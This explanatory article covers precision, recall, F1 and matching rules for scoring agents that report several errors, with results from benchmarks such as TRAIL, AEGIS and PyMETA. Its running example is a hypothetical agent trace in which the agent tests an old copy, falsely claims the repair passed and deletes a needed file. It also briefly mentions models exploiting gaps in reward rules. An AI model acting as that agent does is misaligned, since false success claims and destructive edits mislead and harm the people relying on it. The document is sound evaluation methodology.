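# Precision, Recall and F1 for Agents That Must Find Several Errors at Once

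## How is a list of reported errors scored?

Precision, recall and F1 are scores between 0 and 1 that compare a list of answers with a list of the right answers. Researchers use them to test AI agents on tasks in which the agent must find every error in an input that may contain several. The input can be a program, a change to a program, a scientific paper, or a trace, which is the step-by-step log of what an AI agent did on some task. The agent returns a list of reports, each of which is one error the agent says it has found. The makers of the benchmark (a set of test inputs with rules for scoring) have an answer key, which lists the errors they believe are present.

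Scoring starts by matching the reported errors to the entries in the answer key. A reported error that is in the key is a match. One that is not in the key is a false positive, or false alarm, and an entry in the key that no report matches is a false negative, or miss. Whether two descriptions refer to the same error is often debatable, and benchmarks use different rules to decide. The example below avoids this problem because every place where an error could occur is numbered.

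### Three reviewers of one trace

In an example trace, an AI agent takes 40 steps to try to repair a program, and five of them are faulty. At step 6 the agent misread the bug description, at step 13 it edited the wrong file, at step 21 it ran the tests on an old copy of the program, at step 22 it announced that the repair had passed, and at step 34 it deleted a file the program needs. The base rate, the share of checkable places that actually contain an error, is 5/40, or 0.125.

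Three reviewers check this trace. They could be people or AI models; the arithmetic is the same.

The cautious reviewer reports only steps 6 and 34. The balanced reviewer reports steps 6, 13, 21, 29 and 34, which wrongly includes step 29 and misses step 22. The over-flagging reviewer reports 20 steps, half the trace, including all five faulty ones.

Precision is the share of a reviewer's reports that match an error in the answer key. Recall is the share of errors in the answer key that the reviewer found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two when they differ.

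| Reviewer | Reports | Matches | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Balanced | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Over-flagging | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Someone who acts on the cautious reviewer's list wastes no time on correct steps but leaves three faults in place. With the over-flagging reviewer's list, they must check four steps, on average, for every fault they find.

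Precision and recall are each easy to push to 1.00 if the other does not matter. A reviewer who reports only the most obvious error will usually have perfect precision, and one who reports all 40 steps will always have perfect recall. We therefore want one score that is high only when both are high.

### How F1 combines precision and recall

To take the harmonic mean of two numbers, one averages their reciprocals and then takes the reciprocal of the result. Write M for the number of matches, N for the number of reports and K for the number of entries in the answer key. Precision is M/N and recall is M/K, so their reciprocals are N/M and K/M. The average of those is (N + K)/2M. Turning it upside down gives

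F1 = 2M / (N + K),

which is twice the matches divided by reports plus real errors. For the balanced reviewer that is 8/10, for the over-flagging reviewer 10/25. The derivation assumes one-to-one matching, in which each report pairs with at most one error and each error with at most one report. Otherwise the M in precision and the M in recall could be different numbers.

Since the reports consist of matches and false alarms, and the answer key of matches and misses, the same score can also take the form

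F1 = 2M / (2M + false alarms + misses).

A false alarm and a miss lower F1 by the same amount when the number of matches stays fixed. The F-beta score is a weighted version of F1 that lets an evaluator count one more heavily than the other.

F1 uses the harmonic mean because the arithmetic mean can be high even when precision or recall is very low. The arithmetic mean would give the cautious reviewer 0.70, the balanced reviewer 0.80 and the over-flagging reviewer 0.63. The ranking is the same as under F1, but the over-flagging reviewer gets 0.63 even though 15 of its 20 reports are false alarms. The harmonic mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by (P − R)² / 2(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. This gap is zero when the two are equal and grows with the square of their difference. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a textbook chapter, gives the more extreme example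 of a search engine that returns every document it holds when one in 10,000 is relevant. Its recall is perfect, so the arithmetic mean is about 50%, while the harmonic mean is 0.02%.

The same effect is visible when F1 is rewritten as a weighted average, as Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) do in *A Review of the F-Measure*. The weight on recall is P/(P + R) and the weight on precision is R/(P + R), so whichever number is worse counts for more. For the over-flagging reviewer, the perfect recall gets a weight of only 0.2, and the poor precision of 0.25 gets the remaining 0.8. For the cautious reviewer, the weak recall gets a weight of 0.71. Christen and his co-authors regard this as a defect, because the relative importance of precision and recall changes with the results of the systems being compared, instead of being chosen by the evaluator.

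The measures come from information retrieval, the study of finding relevant documents in a collection. There, the answer key is the set of relevant documents, and the reports are the documents that a search returns. *Evaluation*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on the subject, traces precision and recall to a list of six measurable qualities that Cyril Cleverdon drew up in 1966, which also included the delay before an answer and the effort a user must spend. To get a single number, van Rijsbergen measured the mismatch between the relevant set and the returned set. He counted the documents in only one of the sets and divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. F1 is one minus this quantity, which is 15/25, or 0.60, for the over-flagging reviewer.

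He also tried to justify the formula from what users want. His assumption was that a user may give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, yet refuse to make the same trade a second time. The harmonic mean fits that assumption. So do other formulas, as van Rijsbergen conceded when he wrote that his framework does not single out one measure. Christen and colleagues press the point: the geometric mean, the square root of precision times recall, fits equally well, and the choice between them "seems arbitrary". (It would give the over-flagging reviewer 0.50.)

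The F-measure also got its name by accident. According to a recollection that Christen and his co-authors pass on, the letter F came from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book that somebody mistook for this one. The measure entered the evaluation of language technology in 1992 through the fourth Message Understanding Conference, a competition for systems that extract facts from text. Chinchor's *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* sets out the competition's scoring rules.

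In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) criticizes the score more harshly, calling it "based on a mistake" and unsuitable for most of the contexts in which people use it. He grants that a harmonic mean is often the right way to average rates. Christen and his co-authors dispute this for precision and recall, arguing that the two are shares of different totals and have no common unit. Precision estimates the probability that a report is right, and recall estimates the probability that an existing error gets reported, but their harmonic mean is not the probability of any event.

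The same review describes a related score, F\*, which is easier to interpret. It is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct items that appear on either list. The over-flagging reviewer scores 5/20, the balanced reviewer 4/6 and the cautious reviewer 2/5. F\* always ranks systems in the same order as F1.

A more practical problem is that very different reviewers can get the same F1. A reviewer who makes nine reports on the 40-step trace, four of them correct, has a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 8/14, or 0.57, the same F1 as the cautious reviewer. This reviewer found twice as many faults as the cautious one but also raised five false alarms. F1 alone doesn't show that difference, which is why Christen and colleagues advise researchers never to publish it without precision and recall beside it. The advice is sound and adds only two columns to a table.

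### Why plain accuracy fits badly

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. It can be computed for a trace because each of the 40 steps is either faulty or sound, and a reviewer either reports it or does not. The balanced reviewer is correct on 38 steps (0.950), the cautious reviewer on 37 (0.925) and the over-flagging reviewer on 25 (0.625).

Suppose a fourth reviewer returns an empty list. This reviewer is correct on all 35 sound steps and so has an accuracy of 0.875, far higher than that of the over-flagging reviewer, who found every fault. The cautious reviewer is correct on only two more steps. F1 for the empty list is 0. Accuracy distinguishes the reviewers even less when errors are rarer. If the trace had 400 steps with the same five faults, and the reviewers made the same reports, all four accuracies would lie between 0.96 and 1.00, while precision, recall and F1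 would not change. Document search is an extreme case, since more than 99.9% of a collection is normally irrelevant to any given query, and *Evaluation in information retrieval* rejects accuracy for that reason.

The difficulty is greater with free text, because there is no definite number of true negatives, meaning possible errors that the reviewer rightly did not report. Someone who writes that a scientific paper's sample is too small for the claim in its abstract has not chosen that error from a fixed list. One could count true negatives by sentence, by claim, or by pair of claims that might contradict each other, and each method would give the same review a different accuracy. F1 avoids this problem because its formula does not include true negatives. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) gives this as the case for F1 in document search, where correctly ignoring an arbitrarily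 large number of documents ought not to raise the score.

*Dementia-related volumetric assessments in neuroradiology reports* uses the same reasoning to measure how far two radiologists agreed when marking phrases about loss of brain volume in brain-scan reports. Most words had no mark from either radiologist, which makes Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement, unreliable. The study therefore treated one radiologist's marks as the answer key and computed the other's F1. Swapping the two radiologists exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1, 2M / (N + K), unchanged.

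In some tasks, it is a mistake to leave out the correct silences (true negatives). Christen and colleagues give the example of cancer screening, where healthy people have a strong interest in being recognised as healthy. Two tests can have the same F1 although one clears 98% of healthy people and the other only 86%. The same concern applies to some extent to lists of errors when the places that could contain an error can be counted. The remedy is to also compute what van Rijsbergen's chapter calls fallout, the share of sound places that a reviewer wrongly reports. Fallout is 15/35, or 0.43, for the over-flagging reviewer and 1/35, or 0.03, for the balanced one. It cannot be computed for a free-text review of a paper, so precision is the only measure of false alarms there.

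Fallout also makes plain what the base rate does to precision. The chapter gives the relation, with G for the base rate:

precision = (recall × G) / (recall × G + fallout × (1 − G)).

For the over-flagging reviewer (recall 1, fallout 0.43, G 0.125), the formula gives a precision of 0.25, as in the table. If half the steps in the trace were faulty and the reviewer's recall and fallout stayed the same, precision would rise to 0.70. Precision therefore depends on the input as well as on the person or model that checks it, so precision figures from two benchmarks with different base rates are not directly comparable.

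### One cause or a set of causes

In many diagnostic tasks, the reviewer must name a single cause, such as the component that failed or the step that made the run fail. With one entry in the answer key and one required report, N and K are both 1, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reviewer can't trade precision for recall because the length of the list is fixed. On the 40-step trace, by contrast, a reviewer who reports only one step, and is right about it, has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33.

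Assuming a single fault can also produce a wrong answer, not just a short one. *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?* (Poole and Provan, 2013; written in 1990) shows this with a circuit of four switches, a, b, c and d. All four should be open, and each can fail by closing. Current flows if a has closed, or if b has closed together with c or d. Somebody observes a current. Before that, the switches had independent failure probabilities of 0.016 for a, 0.10 for b, 0.15 for c and 0.10 for d.

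If the diagnosis must name exactly one fault, it has to be a, whatever the failure rates are, because no other switch can let current through by failing alone. Yet the probability that only a has failed is 0.28, while the probability that b and c have both failed, with a and d intact, is 0.34. The paper's probabilities for all combinations of two or more faults add up to 0.72, so the single-fault diagnosis is wrong more often than it is right. That diagnosis results from the task's single-fault rule more than from the evidence.

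The switch individually most likely to have failed is b, with probability 0.63, but b alone cannot explain the current, so asking for the most likely switch does not solve the problem. F1 instead scores the whole list. If the failed switches are b and c, the list "b, c" earns 1.00, the list "b" earns 0.67 because it is correct but incomplete, and the list "a" earns 0.

Poole and Provan raise a second problem, which also affects scores over sets. What counts as one fault depends on the level of detail. A broken power supply is one fault to someone who replaces the whole unit and several faults to someone who opens it up. The trace has the same ambiguity. At step 21 the agent tested an old copy of the program, and at step 22 it announced success based on that test. A benchmark maker could reasonably call this one error. The answer key would then have four entries, and the balanced reviewer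 would have found all of them. Without any change to the review, its recall would rise from 0.80 to 1.00 and its F1 from 0.80 to 0.89.

Their main conclusion is that the best diagnosis depends on what it will be used for. They show this by attaching payoffs to the same circuit. If replacing a failed switch earns a dollar, replacing a working one costs a dollar, and overlooking a failed one costs nothing, it pays to replace b alone. If every failed switch left in place costs ten dollars, it pays to replace all four, although two of them have probably not failed together with the rest. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the payoffs alone change which list is better. When the ten-dollar penalty is applied to the 40-step trace, the over-flagging reviewer loses 10 and the cautious one loses 28, which reverses their order under F1. The balanced reviewer loses 7 and still comes out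 best.

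## When does a report match a real error?

The reviewers of the 40-step trace were easy to score because each report was only a step number. Most agents report a place in the trace, a kind of error and a sentence or two of explanation. Any one of these can be right while the others are wrong, so an evaluator has to decide which must be right for a report to count as a match.

Suppose the answer key also sorts the five faults into categories. Step 6 is a misreading, steps 13 and 34 are file errors, step 21 is a testing error, and step 22 is a false claim. A new reviewer reports five errors: a misreading at step 6, a testing error at step 13, a false claim at step 23, and file errors at steps 29 and 34.

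| What must agree | Matches | Reports | Key entries | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, anywhere in the trace | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Step, give or take two | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Exact step | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Exact step and category | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the two file errors count as one entry because only the presence of a category in the trace matters. The reviewer did the same work in every row, but the score ranges from 0.40 to 1.00. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could favour one agent over another, so benchmark makers need to choose the rule in advance and publish it with the scores.

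### Category and location in TRAIL

The benchmark *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) applies three such rules side by side. It contains 148 traces of AI agents at work, of which 117 come from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, and 31 from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs to repair in real software. To provoke errors in the software traces, the researchers gave the agent extra constraints, such as a limit on output length.

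Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through the traces step by step (the logging format calls a step a span). For each error, they recorded the step's identifier, the category, the evidence, a description and the impact. The answer key contains 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace. Of these, 353 are formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. When reviewers rechecked 63 of the traces, they changed between 5% and 6% of the steps.

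An agent under test must return a category and a step for every error it reports. Category F1 uses only the categories. For each category, the scorer computes an F1 by comparing the traces in which the agent reported it with the traces in which the answer key lists it. The scorer then averages these scores, giving more weight to common categories. Location accuracy compares only the step identifiers. Joint accuracy requires both the category and the step to be correct.

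The 841 errors lie in 575 of the 1,987 steps, so many errors share a step with another. Under a score that counts steps, the agent gets full credit for such a step once it reports anything there, even if it noticed only one of two errors. The joint rule counts the two errors separately unless they also share a category.

Repeated errors also complicate matching. If an agent makes the same formatting mistake at steps 4, 9 and 15, the answer key lists it only at step 4, because TRAIL's instructions are to mark the first instance. For "resource abuse", meaning excessive calls to a tool, the last instance counts instead. The agent being tested receives the same instructions. If it reports the formatting mistake at step 9, it has identified the mistake correctly but still fails on location.

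### Does location accuracy penalise extra reports?

The TRAIL paper gives no formula for location accuracy, and later papers define it in incompatible ways. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of the key's faulty steps that the agent recovers, and joint accuracy as the share of the key's step-category pairs that it recovers, so both are forms of recall. Both are computed for each trace and then averaged. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also treats joint accuracy as recall, and points out that category F1 does penalise reports of absent categories. But *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines both measures as precision. Its location accuracy is the share of the agent's reported steps that are in the key, and its joint accuracy is the share of the agent's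 reported step-category pairs that are in the key.

The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. On the 40-step trace, the over-flagging reviewer would have a location accuracy of 1.00 under the recall definition and 0.25 under the precision definition. The cautious reviewer would have 0.40 and 1.00, respectively.

The original scores are more likely to be recall. TRAIL's prompt includes an instruction to find every error, which fits a score based on coverage. If the scores are recall, extra reports don't lower them, and an agent that listed every step would get a perfect location score. This evidence is indirect, so anyone ranking location scores from two papers together should first check that both used the same definition.

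Publishing precision and recall separately removes the doubt. *CodeTracer* (2026), which tests how well models find faulty steps in the traces of coding agents, does this:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.1% | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.6% | 15.8% | 16.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest recall by a narrow margin, but its lower precision puts it well behind GPT-5 on F1. Its F1 is almost level with that of Claude Sonnet 4, which found fewer faulty steps but raised fewer false alarms per correct detection.

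A location rule also needs a tolerance, which can be zero. A looser tolerance raises the score of a random guesser as well as that of a competent reviewer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o, by then an old model, had to find one target step in each of 143 TRAIL traces from the steps' names, statuses and attributes. It never named the exact step, but it came within two steps on 18% of the traces. A random guess would do so about 15% of the time, because a tolerance of two steps accepts up to five positions and the traces had about 32 steps.

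### TRAIL's results since May 2025

In May 2025 the best of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the GAIA traces it scored 0.389 for category, 0.546 for location and 0.183 for the two jointly. Those figures are now history, although the leaderboard did not show it: in August 2026 Patronus AI's *TRAIL* leaderboard still had no entry later than May 2025. (Patronus AI is the company that made the benchmark. Two of the leaderboard's tables also credit Gemini's scores to Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose joint score was 0.)

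In a newer paper, *AgentCompass*, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) tested a system that first plans which steps to examine and then analyses them. In another, Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron, which searches a trace through many small queries and checks each claim against the log before relying on it. They also used the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol to run TRAIL's own method, in which a model reads the trace once and lists the errors.

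| Date and system | GAIA: category | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: category | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.389 | 0.546 | 0.183 | 0.148 | 0.238 | 0.050 |
| Sept 2025, AgentCompass | 0.309 | 0.657 | 0.239 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.051 |
| Oct 2026, single reading, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Oct 2026, Sauron, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
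| Oct 2026, Sauron, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

In a single reading, GPT-5.6 Sol located about as many faulty steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 months earlier. The comparison is rough because Sanayei and colleagues standardised the step identifiers before scoring. In their own experiment, which scored every system the same way, Sauron's search method doubled the joint score on GAIA from 0.22 to 0.44 and raised the cost of the full benchmark from $405 to $841.

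Some of Sauron's advantage in locating errors could come from reporting more steps. For each category it judges present, it reports every step that its verified evidence cites, and recall doesn't penalise extra steps. But longer lists can't explain Sauron's whole advantage, because it also leads on category F1, which penalises unfounded categories.

The same doubt applies to AgentCompass's results on GAIA, where it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on location but lower on category. Kartik and colleagues attribute the lower category score to translating their own, finer categories into TRAIL's. They also say that their system found real errors missing from the answer key. Reporting more errors would produce the same pattern of scores, and readers can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing how many errors AgentCompass reported.

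The rules give very different scores on the software traces, where Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol has a category F1 of 0.68 but a joint accuracy of 0.10. It often identifies the kinds of error a trace contains but seldom assigns the right kind to the right step. Part of the reason is that the software traces are longer, averaging 33 steps against eight in GAIA. A smaller share of their steps is also faulty, 19% against 39%, so a report placed at random is about half as likely to land on a faulty step.

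More reasoning effort can also raise a model's score under one matching rule while lowering it under another. When Deshpande and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 from medium to high, its location accuracy on GAIA rose from 0.373 to 0.535, but its joint accuracy fell from 0.104 to 0.092.

In a similar case, Raj and colleagues asked a model to keep looking for unexamined evidence over four rounds, and scored the GAIA and software traces together. This raised GPT-5.5's joint accuracy from 0.143 to 0.207 and its category F1 from 0.429 to 0.494. They also ran the experiment four times with Claude Opus 4.8, and ranking the runs by category F1 reversed their order by joint accuracy. The run with the highest category F1 (0.543) had the lowest joint accuracy (0.152), and the run with the lowest category F1 (0.505) had the highest joint accuracy (0.197). Four runs are too few to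 prove anything, but this pattern would be expected if some runs produced longer lists, since only category F1 penalizes the excess.

### Who erred, and how

When several AI agents work together, an error can be located by agent instead of by step. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *AEGIS*, a benchmark for this case. They started from runs in which a team of agents had solved its task, and used a language model to insert errors by altering what one of the agents read or corrupting what it wrote. They kept only the runs that then failed. The inserted errors are the answer key, so no annotator had to find them. The benchmark has 9,533 traces, with 14 types of error.

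Aegis computes F1 at three levels: faulty agents, error types, and pairs that join an agent to its error type. The pair level is needed because the two simpler scores can both be perfect when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the planner skipped a check and the programmer wrote an endless loop, but a report attributes the loop to the planner and the skipped check to the programmer. The report has the right agents and error types, so it scores 1.00 at both levels. Its pair score is 0 because neither error is matched to the right agent.

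Actual results show the same drop. When Kong and colleagues pooled the counts over all test traces, o3 had an F1 of 0.40 for agents, 0.22 for error types and 0.08 for pairs. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, on their data. Its agent score rose from 0.36 to 0.77, which on its own would suggest that the problem was largely solved, but its pair score rose only from 0.05 to 0.17.

### Overlapping passages of text

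An error in a document or translation is a stretch of words rather than a numbered step. The agent's stretch will rarely begin and end exactly where the annotator's does, so the matching rule needs a minimum overlap.

Suppose the coding agent wrote a 40-word final message about its repair. The answer key marks words 5 to 12 as a false statement, and a reviewer marks words 9 to 18. The two passages share 4 words and together cover 14. Their overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of words covered, which is 4/14, or about 0.29. This ratio is called the Jaccard index, and it is the F\* score from the previous section applied to words.

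A common threshold is 0.5. The official CUAD scoring script on Hugging Face uses this value. CUAD is a collection of legal contracts in which a system must find certain clauses. Under this rule, the reviewer's report is a false alarm and the key's entry is a miss. If the reviewer had marked words 7 to 14, the overlap would be 6/10, and the report would match.

If any shared word were enough, the original report would match. So would a report that marked all 40 words, which would not help a reader locate the false statement. That report falls below the threshold because its overlap is only 8/40, or 0.20. But a report that marks only words 8 to 10 also falls below it, with an overlap of 3/8, although a reader sent to those three words would find the false statement at once. An agent that marks single words can therefore agree about every error with annotators who mark whole sentences and still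 score 0.

Another option is to score words instead of errors, which needs no threshold. The first reviewer then has a precision of 4/10, a recall of 4/8 and an F1 of 8/18, or 0.44, instead of failing outright. If J is the Jaccard index, the word-level F1 is 2J/(1 + J), so a Jaccard threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a word-level F1 of 0.67.

However, counting words gives long errors more weight. If a text has one error of 18 words and another of two, a reviewer who finds only the long one has a recall of 0.90 over words and 0.50 over errors. This weighting is hard to justify when the short error is a wrong dose and the long one is a clumsy sentence. Matching whole errors works better for a list that somebody will go through one by one, provided the threshold suits how annotators drew error boundaries.

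### Free text and the judge model

Some reports don't give a usable location. A reviewer who writes "the tests were unreliable" may or may not have found the fault at step 21, where the agent ran the tests on an old copy of the program. Benchmarks often use a judge model, a language model that reads a report and an entry in the key and decides whether they describe the same error.

The judge's instructions then become the matching rule. A lenient judge accepts the sentence about unreliable tests because it points to the right part of the trace, while a strict judge rejects it because it doesn't mention the old copy. If a reviewer submits three clearly correct reports, one wrong report and this sentence for the 40-step trace, its F1 is 0.80 with the lenient judge and 0.60 with the strict one. Different judge models may also disagree given the same instructions.

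Sanayei and colleagues offer some evidence from a related task on where such disagreements arise. They compared their verifier's verdicts with those of human annotators on whether agents had met each of 2,586 written requirements, and found 65 disagreements. In 48 of these, the verifier interpreted the requirement more strictly than the annotators did, and only three were disputes about what the evidence showed. If judges of error reports behave similarly, adding examples of borderline matches to the instructions should help more than using a judge that is better at interpreting the trace.

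Judge models can also introduce errors into the answer key. Kong and colleagues tested their models on Who&When, an older benchmark that explains each mistake in free text, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each explanation to one of their 14 error types. If Gemini chose the wrong type, the key would be wrong, and a model that diagnosed the mistake correctly would lose credit.

### One report, one error

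When several reports fit the same error, or one report fits several errors, a rule for comparing two descriptions is not enough to decide how to count them. The F1 formula assumes one-to-one matching, in which each report and each error belongs to at most one pair. This is also called bipartite matching, because every pair takes one item from each of two groups, the reports and the errors.

Suppose a reviewer of the 40-step trace writes five reports without step numbers. A judge first compares each report with each of the five faults and notes which pairs are acceptable.

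| Report | Faults it could describe | Final partner |
|---|---|---|
| A. It took outdated test output as proof that the repair worked. | 21, 22 | 22 |
| B. It ran the tests on an old copy of the program. | 21 | 21 |
| C. It changed a file that it should have left alone. | 13, 34 | 13 |
| D. It deleted a file that the program needs. | 34 | 34 |
| E. It made too many web searches. | none | none |

The scorer then works down the list:

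1. Report A takes the first fault that fits, step 21.
2. Report B fits only step 21, which is no longer free. The scorer checks whether A can move, finds that A also fits step 22, moves it there and gives step 21 to B.
3. Report C takes step 13 and report D takes step 34.
4. Report E fits nothing and is a false alarm. Step 6 has no partner and is a miss.

This gives four matches and an F1 of 8/10, or 0.80. Without the move in the second step, B would have counted as a false alarm and step 22 as a miss, for an F1 of 0.60. A longer example may require a chain of moves, in which one report displaces another, which displaces a third. The procedure ends when no chain adds a match. If the comparison produces a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no, the scorer looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity.

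The restriction matters most when an agent repeats itself. Suppose there are five faults and a reviewer submits five reports. Three describe the fault at step 21, one describes the fault at step 34, and one is wrong. If every acceptable report counts as a match, precision is 4/5 = 0.80. The reviewer has found only two of the five faults, so recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.53. Using the four matched reports as M in the formula 2M / (N + K) would wrongly give an F1 of 0.80, the same as the balanced reviewer's. With eight reports that all describe one fault, the same mistake would give an F1 of 16/13, which is above the maximum of 1.

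Suppose a program has five errors and an agent submits five reports, of which three describe the same error, one describes a second error, and one is wrong. Under one-to-one matching, two of the three repeated reports count as false alarms, and precision, recall and F1 are all 0.40. This is arguably too harsh, since a reader can recognise a repetition faster than they can refute a false claim. If the scorer merges the repeated reports before matching, two of the remaining three reports are correct and F1 rises to 0.50. Merging suits a test of what an agent noticed, but repetitions should lower the score if the test measures how useful the list is to a busy programmer.

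If one report can match several errors, a vague report can score higher than a precise one. A reviewer who writes only "the agent mishandled its files and its tests" could get credit for steps 13, 21 and 34, which gives a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. The cautious reviewer, who named two faults exactly, has an F1 of 0.57. One-to-one matching limits the vague report to one match and an F1 of 0.33, but it is also unfair to some honest reports. For example, "it tested an old copy and then announced success" names two faults precisely but earns credit for only one. Splitting compound sentences into separate reports before matching solves this, but gives the scorer another decision to make.

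These problems grow when the score is also a training signal, because the model will learn to exploit any gap in the scoring rule. In one of their training methods, Kong and colleagues give full credit for a correct pair of agent and error type. If only the agent or only the error type is correct, the pair gets partial credit, but only the first time the model names that agent or error type. Wrong and repeated pairs lose points, and a further penalty applies once the list is more than twice as long as the answer key. They divide the result by the highest attainable score so that traces with many errors do not dominate. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-14B's pair score only from 0.055 to 0.068, far less than training on the correct answers did, so the safeguards against padding were not enough to teach the model to find the errors.

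## How are scores combined across many inputs?

A benchmark usually contains many inputs, each with its own counts of matches, reports and real errors. Researchers combine these counts into one score in four common ways, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two agents.

For example, a test set might contain two traces. The short trace has one error, a misreading of the task. The long trace has nine: eight formatting mistakes and one false claim. Agent A makes four reports, all correct: the misreading in the short trace, and two formatting mistakes and the false claim in the long one. Agent B makes one report on the short trace, a false alarm about formatting. Its nine reports on the long trace cover all eight formatting mistakes and include one more false alarm about formatting.

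Agent A's F1 is 1.00 on the short trace and 6/12, or 0.50, on the long one. Agent B's F1 is 0 on the short trace and 16/18, or 0.89, on the long one. In the formulas below, M, N and K again stand for the numbers of matches, reports and entries in the answer key. The index i stands for an input and t for an error type.

| Summary | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (pooled) | 2ΣMᵢ / (ΣNᵢ + ΣKᵢ) | 0.57 | 0.80 |
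| Macro F1 | mean over error types of 2Mₜ / (Nₜ + Kₜ) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Sample-averaged F1 | mean over inputs of 2Mᵢ / (Nᵢ + Kᵢ) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact-set match | share of inputs with Mᵢ = Nᵢ = Kᵢ | 0.50 | 0 |

Micro F1 adds up the counts from all inputs before dividing, which gives 8/14 for agent A and 16/20 for agent B. Macro F1 scores each error type separately. Agent A gets 0.40 for formatting mistakes and 1.00 for each of the other two types, while agent B gets 0.89 for formatting mistakes and 0 for the others. Sample-averaged F1 gives the two traces equal weight, and exact-set match gives credit only when the list is complete and has no false alarms.

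The names for these measures vary between fields. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), on hate speech detection, uses "example-based" for averages over inputs, "label-based" for averages over types and "subset accuracy" for exact-set match. Some translation researchers use "macro" for averages over inputs, so a macro F1 without a definition is ambiguous.

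### Common types and rare types

Pooled F1 is an average of the F1 scores on the individual inputs, with each input weighted by its number of reports plus its number of real errors. For agent B, the long trace has a weight of 18/20 and the short one 2/20, so failing completely on the short trace lowers its pooled F1 only slightly. For agent A, the long trace has a weight of 12/14, because the weights depend partly on how much each agent reports.

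Common error types dominate a pooled score. In TRAIL, an agent that found all 353 formatting and instruction-following errors but none of the other 488 errors would have a pooled F1 of 0.59. Its macro F1 would be far lower because it averages two perfect scores with a zero for every other type.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports micro and macro F1 for a related task, assigning topics to texts. On the Reuters collection, one version of the classifier always chose the most common topic and scored 41.6% micro F1 and 10.9% macro F1. A version that assessed each topic separately raised macro F1 to 38.2% with almost no change in micro F1, so a reader who saw only this pooled score would have missed the improvement.

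Macro averaging has the opposite problem because it gives a type with two examples as much weight as one with 200. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) illustrates this with one rare and one common label. Perfect predictions on the rare label raise macro F1 to 0.84, while the same improvement on the common label raises it only to 0.59.

The paper also shows that guessing can raise macro F1. If a system can't tell which inputs have a rare label, it maximises macro F1 by assigning the label to all of them, and micro F1 by assigning it to none. Suppose 2 of 100 traces contain a rare error that an agent cannot recognise. If the agent never reports the error, its F1 for that type is 0. If it reports the error in every trace, its F1 for that type is 4/102, or about 0.04, which slightly raises the macro average. Suppose the agent also makes 100 reports of other errors, 80 of them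 correct, and the answer key lists 100 such errors. The guesses would then lower its micro F1 from 0.79 to 0.54.

### Credit only for the complete list

*PyMETA* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied all four summaries to errors in students' Python programs. Experts ran each program, repaired the first error they saw, and repeated this until no explicit error remained. If the repaired program still failed a test, they added the label "logic error". This gave 187 labels for 97 programs, which the researchers had chosen because they were difficult for an older model. The researchers then asked four recent models to list the types of error in each program.

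| Summary | Range over the four models |
|---|---|
| Sample-averaged F1 | 78.7–81.1% |
| Micro F1 | 78.4–80.9% |
| Macro F1 | 64.1–70.2% |
| Exact-set match | 43.3–48.5% |

Which model scores best also depends on how the scores are combined. The macro scores rest on few examples of the rarer errors, since the 187 labels cover 13 types. Tang and colleagues left out types that never appear in the answer key. Otherwise, a single false alarm for one of those types would have added a zero to the average.

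The models' F1 is about 80% while their exact-set match is below 50% because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. Each exact match has an F1 of 1.00, so the remaining programs must average between 0.62 and 0.64, close to the 0.67 a model gets for naming one of two errors and nothing else. The models therefore usually got part of the list right when they failed to get all of it. Exact-set match scores such an answer the same as a completely wrong one, which makes sense if a program is useless until someone has fixed every error, but not if each correct report saves a programmer some work.

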